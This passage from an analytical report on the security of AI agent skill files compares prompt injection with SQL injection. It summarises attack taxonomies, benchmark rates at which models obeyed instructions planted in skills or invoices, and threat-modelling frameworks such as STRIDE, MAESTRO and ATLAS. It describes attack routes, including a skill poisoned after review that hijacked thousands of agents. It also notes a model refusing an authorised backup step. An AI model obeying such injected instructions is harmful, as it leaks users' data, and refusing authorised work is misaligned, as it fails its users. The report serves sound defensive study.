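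3. The program sends the customer's text separately, as the value for the gap.
4. The database compares product names with that text.

If the customer types SQL, the database searches for a product with that text as its name and finds none. It has already fixed the command's structure and never parses the customer's text as SQL. The protection therefore works even if nobody recognises the input as malicious.

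A language model has nothing like step 2. It takes a single sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ, and computes how likely each possible next token is, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The system prompt, the skill and the supplier's invoice are all in that sequence, and any of them can affect any later token, including the one that begins a request to send mail. Putting markers around the invoice makes the model less likely to follow instructions inside it, but the model may still follow them.

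*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, is the best-known statement of this argument. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. Developers can try to detect such instructions, train models to put the real instructions first, or mark which text is data. In his view, all these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

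David C worries mainly about people who know web security well and therefore expect such a fix. He fears that AI will repeat the pattern of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

MITRE rates cleaning the input as highly effective, but David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

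### The confusable deputy

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as code injection. In a confused deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into acting for them. The idea is decades old, and David C links to MITRE's existing entry for it, CWE-441. He therefore uses an established category even while arguing that prompt injection differs from code injection. His claim that the model is "inherently" confusable is new, because a programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy but, he argues, nobody can fully repair this one.

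The remaining option is to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. He recommends, for example, that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. In case B, the injected instruction, a supplier has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the agent couldn't do it either while the invoice was in its context, however the attack was worded.

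A supplier has no permission to write in the user's ledger either, so the rule would also stop the agent from finishing its job. The developer would have to divide the work. One model could read the invoice and return only the supplier, date and amount, and an ordinary program could check these values and enter them. This takes more effort than writing a SKILL.md, but the design would be familiar to a conventional programmer.

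The rule is much less useful in case A, the planted instruction. The skill's author may also be a stranger, but an invoice skill limited to a stranger's privileges couldn't open the user's mailbox.

### Why skills are harder still

In case B, a developer knows where the line between instructions and data should be, because the skill contains instructions and the invoice is data. In case A that line doesn't help, because the planted sentence is among the instructions and so is already trusted. Li and colleagues therefore consider two prominent defences inapplicable to harmful text in a skill. One puts trusted and untrusted text into a structured format, and the other trains models to rank instructions by their source.

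A parameterised SQL query protects the shop from its customers, but not from a programmer who writes a malicious query into the shop's own code. Case A resembles the programmer's attack. In that respect it is a very old problem, a Trojan horse. The difficulty specific to prose is finding the harmful instruction.

Reviewers may also miss a harmful instruction by studying a skill's body and skimming its description, which Li and colleagues point out is the more consequential part. Every skill's description loads at start-up, so a harmful sentence there can affect the agent even if nobody ever uses the skill.

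### Plugins, MCP and skills on nine dimensions

The full comparison by Li and colleagues has nine dimensions: the four properties set by the specification, three that depend on the runtime, and two that concern how people write and distribute extensions.

| Dimension | Plugins | MCP | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set by the specification** | | | |
| Form of the instructions | Protected | Partly exposed | Exposed |
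| Boundary between data and instructions | Protected | Partly exposed | Critically exposed |
| Declaration of capabilities | Protected | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Scope and duration of trust | Protected | Exposed | Critically exposed |
| **Left to the runtime** | | | |
| Where the code runs | Protected | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to exposed |
| Isolation | Protected | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to critically exposed |
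| Range of permissions | Protected | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to critically exposed |
| **Ecosystem** | | | |
| Review before publication | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |
| Skill needed to write one | High | Medium | Low |

"Critically exposed" means that no control exists and the design adds to the risk, for example by hiding the exposure from the user. The last row is not a security rating, though Li and colleagues note that easy authorship increases supply chain risk.

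Li and colleagues are somewhat generous to plugins. They lower MCP's rating for the form of its instructions because the model reads its tool descriptions as prose. But plugins had prose descriptions too, so they separated data from instructions no more firmly *inside the model*. Plugins were safer mainly because they had a fixed list of requests, which is an ordinary access control. This supports the view that a harmful instruction is an old kind of flaw more than Li and colleagues intended.

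Their more original point is that the rows interact. A runtime can put a skill in a sandbox, but because the skill doesn't have to declare what it needs, neither the user nor an auditing program can tell whether the sandbox is strict enough.

### Nineteen ways to attack

Li and colleagues follow a skill through four phases. An author writes it (creation), a marketplace offers it (distribution), a user installs it (deployment), and the agent acts on it (execution). The phases form a cycle because an author can revise a skill while earlier approvals still apply.

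They then list 19 attack scenarios in seven categories and mark how feasible each one is to remedy. The last three columns give the counts of these marks.

| Category | Scenarios | Fixable now | Needs a new specification | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Lookalike names; inflated rankings; hijacked repositories; packages that a model made up and an attacker later registered; copies that survive a takedown | 4 | 0 | 1 |
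| Consent abuse | Actions beyond the declared scope; changes after installation; declared limits that a runtime ignores | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | Harmful text in the skill; harmful text that the skill retrieves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code execution | Malicious scripts; dependencies that turn malicious later; code fetched from the web | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Data theft | Passwords and keys; environment variables; source code | 0 | 3 | 0 |
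| Persistence | Changes to memory files; changes to configuration | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread between agents | Instructions passed on to other agents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **8** | **2** |

They also record where each exposure comes from. Seven scenarios follow from the specification, six from the freedom it leaves to runtimes, and six from how the ecosystem distributes skills. This distinction, which OWASP's lists lack, is useful because it identifies who can act. For instance, two flaws in Claude Code let a project's configuration files run commands or redirect the user's access tokens. Anthropic could fix both by itself, but no single company can change how every runtime handles a declared limit.

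Case A falls under both harmful text in the skill and password theft, and case B falls under harmful text that the skill retrieves. Case C, the ambiguous instruction, does not fit the taxonomy because every scenario in it requires an attacker.

Li and colleagues set out to separate scenarios by attack method alone, but like OWASP, they sometimes list a method and its result as separate entries. They file a large campaign of password-stealing skills under data theft and under two supply chain scenarios, but not under harmful text in the skill. None of the seven incidents they map is filed under harmful text, which may reflect how they classify incidents more than how the attacks worked.

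### Can small improvements remove the worst threats?

Li and colleagues claim that the most severe threats come from three structural properties: the lack of a boundary between data and instructions, a single approval that lasts indefinitely, and unenforced declarations. They conclude that none of these "is addressable through incremental mitigations alone", but their table marks nine of the 19 scenarios as fixable within the current specification.

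Li and colleagues write the consent gap as *A* minus *D*, where *A* is the set of actions the agent can take and *D* is the set the skill declares. A new specification could require every runtime to enforce *D*. But a runtime can also shrink *A* on its own, for example with the sandbox that would stop the theft in case A. Li and colleagues still class password theft as needing a new specification, because without declarations somebody has to list the permitted addresses by hand.

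Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, is about the worst outcome in Li and colleagues' paper. Security researchers demonstrated it in December 2025 with a skill disguised as an image converter. Li and colleagues class malicious scripts as a problem that sandboxing can fix now, but warn that a strict sandbox would break skills that need wide access to files.

They propose tying the user's approval to a fingerprint of the skill's exact text, so that any change requires a new approval. Getting every runtime to do this would require a new specification, but the technique is conventional. In June 2026, an experiment by the company Air Security exposed a limit of this approach. Its researchers published a skill with clean files that sent agents to an outside documentation page. After the skill passed review, they put harmful instructions on the page and gained control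 of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's fingerprint would have stayed the same throughout, so even this structural reform would have missed the attack.

Li and colleagues mark injection through retrieved text as fixable now, by treating such text as untrusted and cleaning it before the model reads it. They seem to use "fixable" to mean reducible, since they say only that cleaning can shrink the attack surface. David C would probably object to the word "fixable".

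The claim is therefore right about removing the causes in every runtime, but too strong about preventing the losses. Two scenarios remain open. Copies that survive a takedown are a problem with any software people can download. Only the other scenario, harmful text in the skill, is open because of the prose itself. Finding that text requires knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and a description of a sentence or two is too vague to check a long file against.

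### Can models tell a harmful step from a legitimate one?

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by adding harmful instructions to skills for jobs such as editing documents, then giving agents an ordinary task that used the skill. The benchmark has 202 injection-task pairs. Each run took place in a closed container, and a separate model examined the files and command history afterward to decide whether the agent had done the task, the harmful action, or both.

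Some injections were plainly harmful, such as deleting all the user's files. Others were "contextual", such as an instruction to back up every changed presentation to a central server, which may be company policy or theft depending on the office. The researchers ran the contextual injections with no policy, with a policy that authorised the action, and with one that forbade it. A model that understood the context would follow nearly all the authorised instructions and refuse nearly all the forbidden ones.

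The table shows how often each model carried out the injected instruction, in per cent.

| Model | Plainly harmful | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 46.0 | 68.3 | 42.4 |
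| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 |

The exact rates are uncertain. For contextual injections without a policy, the paper's main text gives a range of 41% to 79%, but its full results, which this report uses, run from 8.6% to 67.6%. Haiku has the lowest rate and Gemini 3 Flash the highest in both, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Haiku's low rates may partly reflect weaker ability, since it completed only about two-thirds of the legitimate tasks.

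The gap between the last two columns is the best measure of whether a model used the context. A perfect model would have a gap of 100 points. The largest was under 30, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and Opus 4.5 followed authorised instructions less often than forbidden ones. In one run, Opus 4.5 refused a backup step and described the administrator's authorisation as part of the attack. This is partly an effect of the test, because the researchers wrote the policies in a heavy-handed style that might make a person suspicious too. Even so, a model can refuse everything that looks odd without being able to identify what the user has authorised.

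Schmotz and colleagues report two further results that fit the view that prose differs from code. The position of the harmful line within the file accounted for most of the variation between repeated attempts, while the user's task made little difference. Adding a supporting sentence to the skill's description also raised the success rate by an average of 11 or 14 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. But attacks worked better when the harmful part was in a script, which ordinary code scanners can at least inspect. Those attacks succeeded 72% of the time, against 54% for contextual injections, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

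They also asked models to review skills before use. The models recommended between 4% and 35% of the injected skills, and most of the clean ones. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rejected every injected skill, even when the policy authorised the action. In *TRUSS*, a paper for a 2027 conference, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues got a much worse result from a plain model check, which found only 19% of the injected skills in 84 pairs from the same benchmark. Checking the files against defined safety properties found 94%, and adding a trial run in a sandbox found all of them. This supports the point that a reviewer needs some definition of acceptable behaviour. A trial run would still miss a skill like Air Security's, which became harmful only later.

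### Results on models from 2026

Later studies show that the problem persisted in newer models, though they use different attacks and their rates aren't comparable.

Zhang and colleagues ran 155 attack cases from another benchmark, SkillSafetyBench. The attacks succeeded in 39% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 46% with GPT-5.4. Rewriting the skills with the researchers' tool halved the success rate for GPT-5.5. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites an attack with a success rate of 34% to 57% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

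*SkillHarm* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 86%. OpenAI's Codex agents were the most vulnerable and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 the least. But many of the attacks that failed did so only because the agent never opened the poisoned file. In the runs where the agent did open it, the success rate against Opus 4.7 was higher by as much as 32 percentage points in one setting. Agents that get better at using skills could therefore become easier to attack.

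*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that skills are a special case. All 140 hand-written injections failed in a web browser, but harmful skill files succeeded against the same models, in an average of 33% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 67% with GPT-5.4. These averages cover only a few of the study's 54 attack methods, so they don't estimate how dangerous a typical malicious skill is. The browser result may also overstate how well models resist browser attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that an attacker who adapted to Opus 4.8's responses succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, before safeguards engaged.

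AI companies have released newer models since these tests, and those models may have lower rates. The dispute is partly about what a lower rate would prove.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what makes two flaws the same kind. MITRE classifies flaws by behaviour, so thefts caused by a sentence and by code can share a category. David C classifies them by cause and available fix, which separates prompt injection from SQL injection. MITRE's criterion works well for recording incidents, but David C's is safer for choosing a remedy. A developer who classifies an instruction injected through an invoice as command injection may look for an equivalent of parameterised queries, which doesn't exist.

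They also differ on how much a partial defence is worth. In Skill-Inject, the success rate of plainly harmful injections varied eightfold between models, so the choice of model matters. A low rate may satisfy a company that weighs risks, but it won't satisfy someone who needs a security boundary. An attacker can try again with different wording, whereas a parameterised query blocks SQL injection however the input is worded.

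There is also disagreement about which product has the flaw. If it is the model, there is no known repair, and the flaw looks new. If it is the whole agent, including its tools and permissions, most of the effective measures are decades old: restricting privileges, sandboxing, and requiring confirmation before irreversible actions. David C and Li et al. both argue that the flaw is new, but they recommend mostly these older kinds of measures.

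The control-data argument doesn't apply to case C. "Tidy up old files" was an instruction from the legitimate author, so the agent didn't mistake data for an instruction. MITRE's criterion covers the case, because deleting business records without asking is insecure behaviour whatever the cause.

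## What do threat-modelling methods and attack catalogues add?

OWASP's lists and CWE name problems found in many systems, but they can't identify where a particular agent is exposed. In threat modelling, an analyst describes how a system works and then looks for ways to harm it. Attack catalogues record the steps attackers take in known attacks. Neither approach requires deciding whether prompt injection is an old or a new kind of flaw.

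### STRIDE and a diagram of the invoice skill

STRIDE is probably the best-known method of threat modelling. Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised it in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six threats.

| Threat | Meaning | Example with the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster bills the user in a real supplier's name |
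| Tampering | Changing data or instructions without permission | An intruder edits SKILL.md on the user's disk |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | Nobody can show whether the user approved a payment of 9,000 euros |
| Information disclosure | Giving data to someone with no right to it | The agent forwards the mailbox to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | An enormous attachment stops the agent from finishing |
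| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | A supplier gets the agent to send mail as the user |

To apply STRIDE, the analyst draws a data-flow diagram, with boxes for people, programs and stored data, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between areas that people trust to different degrees, and considers the six threats at each one. The invoice skill's diagram has seven arrows:

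1. From the skill's author, through a marketplace, to the skill folder (crosses a boundary).
2. From the skill folder to the model's context.
3. From the user to the context, carrying the request.
4. From the supplier, through the mailbox, to the context (crosses a boundary).
5. From the model to the runtime, carrying requests for tools (crosses a boundary).
6. From the runtime to the invoice folder and the ledger.
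7. From the runtime to the outside world, carrying mail and network traffic (crosses a boundary).

An analyst who drew the diagram from SKILL.md would leave out the last arrow, for sending mail, because the skill's steps only read it. But the stolen data leaves by that route in both the planted and the injected case, so the diagram has to show everything the agent can do, including actions that aren't in the skill's steps.

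In case B (the injected instruction), the supplier's text tampers with the model's instructions when it enters the context. The supplier gains the user's right to send mail when the runtime accepts the model's request, and the disclosure happens when the mail is sent. One attack therefore gets three labels, as it might on OWASP's lists, but here each label marks a point where someone could add a safeguard.

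Severity also depends on the system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that applies STRIDE to language-model systems, scores the risk of wasted tokens higher in one scenario than in its general list. An attacker needs no privileges in that scenario, while the general score is based on an attacker needing high privileges. By the same reasoning, case B is more serious for an agent that reads mail from anyone than for one that reads only a company's internal documents.

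### Why one audit split Tampering in two

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used STRIDE to decide what their audit tool, ClawAudit, should look for in the source code of the OpenClaw runtime. They marked three trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools and skills, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary they identified the data an attacker could control, the privileged operation that followed, and the component between the two.

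They dropped two of the six threats. They left out denial of service because it mostly shows up only when a program runs and they were reading code, though they kept cases where the code visibly lacked a size limit. They left out repudiation because it concerns the quality of logs, which they considered separate. Both reasons depend on the kind of audit they were doing, so other analysts shouldn't copy the omissions without thinking. Repudiation may matter a great deal to a bookkeeper, for example, who needs records that show who approved a payment.

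They split Tampering because an attacker's text can interfere with an agent at two points, first when the runtime adds text to the prompt or the agent's memory, and later when the runtime turns the model's output into a file path, a command or a skill to load. Different components do these two jobs, and a rule that finds mistakes in one would miss mistakes in the other.

The split is useful beyond this audit. In the online shop, the only mistake was pasting a customer's text into the database command. An agent has a model between the incoming text and the action, which gives the developer a second place to intervene. A program can check whether a file path lies inside the invoice folder, even though no program can reliably check whether an invoice contains an instruction.

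The result was five categories:

| Category | STRIDE threat | What the runtime should check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Whether text may go among the trusted instructions |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Whether a value is safe to execute or load |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | Whether an action stays within its sandbox, folder or size limit |
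| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Whether an address, log line or error message may go out |
| Authentication and authorization | Spoofing | Whether the caller may use this function |

To classify a flaw, Zhang and colleagues go through the five checks in order and stop at the first missing one. If a program writes an outsider's text into a log, for example, the flaw belongs under network and communication, because the repair goes where the program writes the log. The rule works because there is usually a definite place to repair a flaw in code.

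The researchers collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw. They wrote their detection rules from the 229 that appeared before April 2026 and tested them on the 217 that appeared later. Two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, found 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their standard rules. With the new rules added, they found 66.8% and 75.1%.

These figures are somewhat generous because a flaw counted as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the repair had changed, which favours rules that raise many alarms. On OpenClaw's current code, the two scanners with the new rules raised 3,473 and 3,756 alarms. The researchers inspected 25 from each and judged only three in each sample (12%) to be correct. So the categories are a good guide to where to look, but checking the alarms would take a reviewer a lot of time.

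Most of the flaws were familiar. The most common CWE labels were authorization bypass (77 advisories), access to files outside the intended folder (31), and command injection (30). Only three of the 44 Semgrep rules in the five categories concern prompt handling. However, one of the prompt flaws shows that even a folder name can become part of an agent's prose configuration. OpenClaw had inserted the name of a working folder into the system prompt, so whoever named the folder could write text that the model might take as an instruction.

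*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about coding agents. It sorts attacks into six domains, labels them with STRIDE, and argues that many severe failures are old operating-system problems that agents merely speed up by chaining tools together.

For runtimes, that supports the view that the flaws are of an old kind. ClawAudit can't settle the question for skills because it excludes failures that depend on the model's judgement. Even in ordinary code, its rules did badly when a flaw depended on what somebody had intended. For example, a blocklist with a missing entry looked the same as a correct one, and the extended scanners found only 37.5% and 50% of such flaws. An instruction such as "Tidy up old files" is hard to check for the same reason.

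### A seventh letter

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six threat categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and interference with the model's reasoning. *ASTRIDE* also automates the analysis. Three models that can read images examine a data-flow diagram separately, and a fourth model combines their findings into one list of threats.

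They trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with threat labels. Their first measure of success was how closely the models reproduced such labels. A good score on this measure is weak evidence that the system would find the threats in a real agent, where the hard part is often noticing an arrow missing from the diagram.

A seventh letter makes prompt injection hard to forget, but the A stands for a method of attack, while the original letters mostly stand for what goes wrong as a result. Case B would be an A that leads to an E and an I, and an analyst who recorded only the A would leave out the damage. Splitting Tampering avoids this problem. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a threat model for generative agents, instead classifies every threat twice, once under STRIDE and once under one of five areas specific to agents. That takes more work but keeps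 the two kinds of information separate.

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, did without STRIDE and wrote the agent's data flow as a formula:

R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O), where O = Fₙ(Fₚ)

Here S is the system prompt, U the user's request and T the list of tools. The model's reasoning, r, determines the tool Fₙ and its parameters Fₚ. The tool produces the output O, and ρ combines everything into the response R. An attacker can target any of the seven capital-letter terms.

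The formula gives the exact position of a harmful text, but position alone doesn't distinguish every case. If the model loads skills through its file-reading tool, SKILL.md and the supplier's invoice both arrive in O, so cases A and B have the same position. They differ in whether the user meant the agent to take instructions from that source, which the formula has no symbol for.

Gasmi and colleagues also ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models. Attacks succeeded in 73.5% of scenarios when the tools used a vendor's own function-calling interface and in 62.59% with MCP. Chained attacks, which moved from one part of the system to the next, succeeded in 91% to 96%. These rates will have changed with newer models, but the higher success of chained attacks is still a reason to study routes through a system as well as single weak points.

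### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published in February 2025. Its creator, Ken Huang, also leads OWASP's list for agent skills. The method divides an agent system into layers. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that pass from one layer to another.

| Layer | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|
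| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | The mailbox, the invoices and any memory files |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The runtime, and the steps it loads from SKILL.md |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The user's computer, where add_to_ledger.py runs |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The record of what the agent did |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permission rules and confirmation prompts, which affect all the other layers |
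| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace, other agents, and the people who use them |

A skill file fits best in layer 3, because it determines what the agent does. But it is also a marketplace product (layer 7), its script runs on the user's machine (layer 4), and its text is stored on disk (layer 2), so two analysts could easily assign it to different layers. This matters little if they both then trace the threat across layers. The planted instruction comes from layer 7, takes effect in layer 3 and is used to steal passwords that are probably stored in layer 4.

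The layers are most useful in a company where different teams run the marketplace access, the runtime and the machines. An analyst who traces a threat through the layers can see which team could stop it. The layers are less useful to a freelancer who runs everything on one laptop.

A second paper titled *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network, locating threats by layer and scoring their severity. It calls STRIDE inadequate for agents because STRIDE models a system as static, while an agent's behaviour changes as it plans and remembers. This criticism is partly fair, since the invoice diagram would be out of date as soon as the user installed a second skill. But the analyst can redraw it, and a MAESTRO analysis also goes out of date when somebody adds a component.

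### MITRE ATLAS as a record of attacks

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage of the attack, and by technique, which is how the attacker pursues it. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, ranging from reconnaissance to impact.

Each technique also has a "maturity" label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a *feasible* technique as one that has worked in research, a *demonstrated* technique as one that has worked in a realistic exercise or demonstration, and a *realized* technique as one that an attacker has used in a real incident. OWASP's lists have no comparable label for individual attack methods.

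MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents in autumn 2025, together with the security company Zenity. In July 2026 it expanded the part about tools, which now covers skills by name. The entries in MITRE (2026) that matter most for prose configuration are these:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the system prompt, tool settings or safety settings | Demonstrated |
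| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Puts instructions into the agent's memory or a long conversation | Demonstrated |
| Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions | Hides instructions in a tool description or skill file | Demonstrated |
| Tool Poisoning: Implementation | Hides harmful behaviour in a tool's code | Realized |
| Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response | Makes a tool return harmful instructions | Feasible |
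| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Puts harmful text where an honest tool will fetch it | Feasible |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools | Offers a poisoned tool or skill to the public | Realized |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses the agent's own tools to send data out | Realized |

MITRE distinguishes case A from case B more clearly than any of the lists. It defines a poisoned tool as one that appears harmless but whose instructions, code or responses make the agent do something materially different. It treats a tool that works as described but fetches harmful text from elsewhere as a different technique. The planted sentence about passwords therefore belongs under Definition and Instructions, but the supplier's invoice does not.

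Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application most closely describes the delivery in case B. The entry lists email as a route and mentions invoices with embedded instructions. In the full case, the attacker gets the text into the mailbox, the agent reads it (indirect prompt injection), and the agent's mail tool sends the data out. A defender can look for traces of each step, whereas a single label such as "prompt injection" covers only the second.

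MITRE also gives poisoned code in tools the maturity label "realized", but labels poisoned instructions only "demonstrated". Criminals may still rely mostly on code, or MITRE may have fewer documented cases of poisoned instructions. The sub-technique for instructions was new in this version.

David C recommends lowering the agent's privileges while it handles a stranger's text. ATLAS also lists attacks whose instructions wait for a later event, partly to get around controls that apply only to the current turn. So the restriction has to last for as long as the text, or anything the agent saved from it, can still influence the model.

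In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) gave ATLAS a "no" for its coverage of multiple agents and tools, and gave Cisco's own framework a "yes" in every row of the same comparison. The ATLAS rating was harsh even in December 2025, after the first agent techniques had come out, and it is now out of date.

### From single techniques to routes

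An investigation of OpenClaw that MITRE (2026) published in February shows one use for such a catalogue. The investigators matched attacks to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of each attack, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Defending a chokepoint can stop several attacks that look unrelated on a list of risks. By May, MITRE (2026) had also turned some techniques into practice attacks so that defenders could test their own systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

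Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, automated the search for routes. Their program takes facts about a group of agents, such as which tools each one has and which agents exchange data, and combines them with rules to produce an attack graph. A rule for case B might look like this (an invented example in the same notation):

```
mailboxStolen :-
    readsOutsideText(invoiceAgent),
    followsInjection(model),
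    canSendMail(invoiceAgent).
```

The result comes before the `:-` sign and the conditions come after it. All three conditions must hold, much as in the "lethal trifecta", but a program can apply the test to a system with too many agents and tools for a person to check every combination. The researchers tried it on a trip planner and an automatic email responder and found routes to data theft and misinformation.

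The second condition is the difficult one because an injection works on a given model only some of the time, but a fact in this notation is either true or false. Gandhi and colleagues point out that ATLAS doesn't list which model versions a technique works against. They started a database that records model versions and success rates, which would need constant updating as new models come out.

### Failures without an attacker

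NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), last revised in 2025, is mainly a set of shared definitions. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and control, and by whether the attack happens during training or in use. Case B is a clear example of its "indirect prompt injection", in which someone other than the user controls material that the model reads. Case A fits its supply chain category only loosely, because that category mostly covers poisoned data and models. As Chang and colleagues note, NIST states that its terms aren't meant to be exhaustive.

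Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failure modes, now in version 2.0, covers both attacks and failures that involve no attacker. The company's AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them, published the first version in April 2025. That version classified failures as security or safety failures, and as new with agents or already known from other AI systems. One of the known safety failures, "misinterpretation of instructions", is the closest category in this comparison to case C, the ambiguous instruction.

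| Method | Question it answers | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Where could someone harm this system? | Information disclosure, starting at the marketplace | Tampering, elevation of privilege and information disclosure, starting at the mailbox | No threat type, but the diagram shows an unchecked deletion |
| ClawAudit's categories | Which component lacks a check? | Outside the audit, which covers runtimes and not skills | Prompt handling | Outside the audit |
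| MAESTRO | Which layers does the problem pass through? | 7, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 3, with a control missing in 6 |
| ATLAS | What steps does the attacker take, and has anyone really done it? | Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions | Prompt Infiltration, then indirect prompt injection | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | What does the attacker want, know and control? | Supply chain attack, loosely | Indirect prompt injection | None |
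| Microsoft, first version | How can an agent fail, with or without an attacker? | Malicious functions, loosely | Cross-domain prompt injection | Misinterpretation of instructions |

The ATLAS entry Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation comes close to case C because it describes the same loss of files, but it requires an adversary. "Misinterpretation" doesn't quite fit either, because the agent read "old files" in a way the words allow. The author's wording is at least as much to blame as the agent's reading.

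An analyst can still find case C with the STRIDE diagram by adding a seventh question at each arrow, which is what happens if the model is simply wrong. If it is wrong at the arrow between the runtime and the invoice folder, the agent deletes business records and nothing stops it.

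## Which secure-development practices still work when the source is prose?

Secure development means keeping flaws out of software and repairing the ones that get through. Some of its practices don't depend on the file being code. For example, a file's digital fingerprint changes when somebody edits it, whether it's written in Python or English. Practices that rely on predicting what a file will do are harder to apply to prose, because a model can act on the same sentence in different ways.

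### NIST's framework and its profile for AI

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF, or SP 800-218) is a set of basic practices that a company can add to whatever way it already develops software. It has four groups:

- **Prepare the Organization:** get people, processes and technology ready.
- **Protect the Software:** guard all components against tampering and unauthorised access.
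- **Produce Well-Secured Software:** release software with as few vulnerabilities as possible.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities:** find the remaining ones, fix them and prevent similar ones.

NIST describes outcomes and expects companies to adapt the practices, so a company can apply them to SKILL.md files. The phrase "all components" is broad enough to include a file that determines what an agent does.

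NIST finalised version 1.1 of the framework in February 2022 and a profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. A profile adds recommendations for a particular use and works only alongside the main framework. SP 800-218A is for developing AI models, not writing skills. A profile for prose configuration could fill that gap, but NIST's project page, last updated in April 2026, lists no profiles from outside organisations.

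The next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), is still a draft. NIST published it on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to Cycode, a security vendor, the draft puts more emphasis on configuration, release testing and safe rollback, all of which matter for skills.

NIST is working on control overlays, which adapt the security controls in SP 800-53, its general catalogue, to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. So far the project page has an outline only for predictive AI. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it under an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead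 of "artificial intelligence".

NIST does not call a prompt or a skill file source code in its descriptions of these documents. But it lists "configuration settings" among the components the overlay project may cover, and a system prompt could count as one. The planned overlay for developers seems less likely to cover prompts, since NIST describes it as mapping controls to the model artifacts and practices in its existing guidance.

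The overlays will also draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2026) released a new draft of that taxonomy on 9 November, with a separate index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

### Nine practices and what they assume

Until NIST gives more guidance, a company has to work out which practices suit prose. The table sorts nine common practices by whether a skill's text meets the assumption each one relies on.

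| Practice | What it assumes | Does prose meet the assumption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control and pinning | Any change to the file is detectable | Yes | Transfers |
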